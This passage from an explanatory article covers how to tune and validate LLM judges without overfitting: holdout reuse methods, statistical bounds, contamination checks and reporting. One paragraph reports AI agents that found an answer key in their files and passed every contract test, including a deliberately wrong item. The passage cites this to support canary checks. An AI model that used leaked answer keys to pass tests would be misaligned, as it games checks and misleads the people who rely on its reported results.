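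*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra computation is usually unnecessary for choosing a classifier. Ordinary cross-validation may well choose an equally good judge, but the winner's score would still be too high to report. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nesting can't fix an unrepresentative sample, incorrect labels or an outer split that separates related items.

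### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

How wrong could the figure be if the team scored all its candidates on the same labels and reported the winner's result? For one fixed candidate and m independent labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured agreement is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²m). For K candidates, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to δ, the risk the team accepts, and solving for ε gives

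ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2m)).

With K = 50 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.11 for 300 labels and 0.06 for 1,000. So with 300 labels, we can be 95% confident that all 50 measured rates, including the winner's, are within about 11 points of their true values. The number of candidates has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm, so even 1,000 candidates would raise the margin on 300 labels only to 13 points. The formula is cautious, since even for a single candidate it gives a margin of 8 points where the usual approximation gives 4.

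The bound holds only if the candidates are fixed before anyone sees their scores. Once the team writes new prompts in response to earlier scores, a different set of labels would have led to different prompts, so counting only the prompts the team tried is no longer enough.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that overfits a leaderboard using only random guesses. It submits many sets of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's labels, and voting combines these small advantages. With 300 labels and 500 random sets, the vote would score about 77% on those labels and 50% on new ones. That is a gap of 27 points, whereas the formula allows an error of only 13 points for 501 candidates fixed in advance.

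Ordinary tuning is much less damaging than this attack. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents search for better models on eight machine-learning tasks, for up to several hundred rounds per task. The agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden data. But seven tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 validation items, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. With 300 labels, chance differences between scores are about four times as large as with 5,000.

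### Two ways to reuse a test set

A team that tunes its judge every month may not be able to afford a new sealed set each time. Researchers have designed methods for querying one test set repeatedly while revealing as little of it as possible.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed the reusable holdout. A program keeps the holdout labels and compares each candidate's score on them with its score on the tuning labels. If the difference is within a threshold, which has random noise added, the program returns the tuning score, so the team learns only that the candidate hasn't noticeably overfitted. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program stops answering once it has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores.

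In a simulation with 10,000 holdout items and random labels, ordinary reuse of the holdout made a classifier with 50% true accuracy appear 63% accurate. The reusable holdout prevented this with a threshold of 4 points, but that threshold would be too tight for a few hundred labels. With 300 tuning and 300 holdout labels, a judge with 85% agreement and no overfitting would still show a gap of more than 4 points between the two sets about one time in six, which would soon use up a small budget.

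The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, stores the best score so far. If a new candidate beats it by a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team can't tell a slightly better candidate from a much worse one. This withholds most of the information the majority-vote attack needs. A practical version replaces the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the two candidates. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. The competition had seen little overfitting, so the test showed that the Ladder did no harm but couldn't show much benefit.

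Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that answers only whether a candidate beat the best so far. Their error bound depends on the number of possible answer sequences instead of the number of candidates. The table shows how many labels would be enough, by each method's proof, to guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence when there are 50 candidates.

| Method | What the team learns | Labels needed |
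|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set, used once | The final judge's score | 185 |
| 50 candidates fixed in advance | All 50 scores | 380 |
| Yes/no Ladder, at most seven improvements | Whether each candidate beat the best so far | 1,100 |
| Original Ladder | A rounded score after each clear improvement | About 30,000 |
| Reusable holdout, budget of one | The tuning score, until a candidate overfits | About 1.3 million |

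These label counts are enough even in the worst case, and far fewer may work in practice. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. Even so, a team with 600 labels has too few for any guarantee in the last two rows, but enough for three sealed test sets of 185 labels each.

Several people sharing one set of labels need even more of them. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers who each keep their own best score would need about five times as many labels as one engineer would for the same guarantee.

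No published study seems to have applied either method to tuning an LLM judge's prompt. The closest case is one of Bertran and colleagues' eight tasks, in which agents trained a reward model and validated it on 5,000 preference pairs. On all eight tasks, agents that received only yes/no answers did at least as well on hidden data as agents that saw full scores. A team therefore loses little by hiding the scores, even when it has too few labels for a useful guarantee.

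Wahi's system hides less of the held-out results. After each round of tuning an agent's prompt, it reports the held-out pass rate but not which cases failed. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain carried over, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19.

### Overlapping text, fresh items and a fixed judge

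Sealing the test set doesn't help if its questions are already in the judge's training data. The usual remedy is to search for shared sequences of words and remove the matches from the training data, as Liu and colleagues did for RewardBench. Overlap can arise without anyone copying the benchmark. RewardBench took some of its items from LLMBar, which contains prompts from Alpaca, a widely used training set. Nectar, a public preference dataset, had 2,394 prompts that matched 381 of RewardBench's. Teams should check where items came from as well as compare their text.

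Word matching misses rewordings and translations, and it can flag harmless stock phrases. Comparing texts by meaning with an embedding model catches some rewordings, but the team has to choose a similarity threshold. Neither method works on a commercial judge, whose training data the team can't search. Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after the model's training cut-off as a more direct safeguard. Queries from the team's recent users meet that condition and may never have appeared online. They stop being private once the team publishes them or sends them to a provider that trains on its customers' data.

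Wahi also recommends canaries, items with a reference answer that no honest system would give. One contract test included one by accident: its answer key listed a full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found the answer key in their files passed all 47 cases, including this one. Without access to the files, they passed 32. A team tuning a judge could add a few deliberately wrong labels and leave them out of the score. A judge that reproduces them has probably seen the labels.

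Varied training data make a fine-tuned judge less likely to learn patterns specific to one benchmark. JudgeLM could handle prompts with and without reference answers after its developers trained it on both. For the same reason, it should also help to include answers from several chatbots, show each pair in both orders, and balance the pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Even with varied data, the judge still needs to be tested on a format or chatbot that was left out of training.

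The final figure applies only to the version of the judge that the team tested. The team can record the exact revision of an open model's weights, but it can usually identify a commercial model only by a dated name. Afrin and Shihab could identify their Claude judge only by such a name, so they released its raw responses, which let others recheck the analysis even if the model changes.

### When labels are scarce

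If a team with only 130 labels tunes its judge on all of them, it may get a slightly better judge but will have no trustworthy estimate of the judge's accuracy. The smallest defensible design is to read about 30 labelled answers while writing the prompt, settle on one version, and test it once on the other 100. At 85% agreement, the margin of error is 7 points either way. The team shouldn't choose between versions by their scores on the 30, because most of the differences would be noise. If it wants to compare a fixed list of prompts written without the labels, it can use nested cross-validation on all 130.

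With 50 labels, the margin of error is 10 points, so a test can reveal a broken judge but little else. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, Wahi skips the held-out set and relies on automatic checks and a model's review of each change. That may be reasonable for deciding whether to keep a change, but it gives no estimate of accuracy. A team that needs an estimate and has so few labels should reserve them for testing instead of tuning on them.

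Teams can tune a judge without human labels. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and Xie, 2026) tuned a judge of code changes on outcomes that software development already records, such as whether tests passed. A second model explained each outcome and set it aside if nothing in the judge's input could account for it. On a held-out dataset labelled by running the code, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the labels rose from 0.36 to 0.60. But this filtering was weak. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, it reduced the share of wrong labels only to 20%. Labels from recorded outcomes may still be good enough for tuning if the team saves its human labels for the test.

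Bertran and colleagues also describe a check for overfitting that needs no extra labels. They reduced each agent's method to a summary of 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent, which matched the original's validation score in 38 of 41 cases. They then made agents overfit on purpose by giving them the validation data. With summaries of 128 tokens, fresh agents failed to reproduce any of the 38 overfitted results and 6 of the 64 others. A team could similarly have a model rewrite its tuned rubric from a short summary, then compare the two rubrics on the tuning labels. If the rewritten rubric loses the gain from tuning, the original may depend on rules that suit only a few items. The check is untested on judges, and it would also fail a rubric that needs its detail.

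### What a report on a judge should disclose

A reader needs enough information to decide whether the measured accuracy applies to another pool, and how much of it could be luck. That requires:

- **The judge:** the model and its dated version or revision, the full prompt, the settings, any cut-off, and the rule for unreadable output. One of Afrin and Shihab's judges gave an unreadable score for up to 21% of items, and they counted each as 0.5.
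- **The labelled items:** where the queries came from, which chatbots wrote the answers, when, how the team selected them, and how they differ from the pool.
- **The labels:** who made them, under which rubric, how often the labellers agreed with each other, and how many labels came from a model, as Wahi openly states.
- **The split:** the number of queries and answers in each part, and whether the team kept queries, domains or chatbots together.
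- **The search:** how many versions the team tried, including discarded ones, whether it wrote later versions after seeing earlier scores, and how many times it used the test set.
- **The overlap:** how the team looked for test items in the training data, and what it could not search.
- **The results:** the four counts of passed and failed answers among those that people called good and bad, for each chatbot where possible, with intervals. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend needs these counts.
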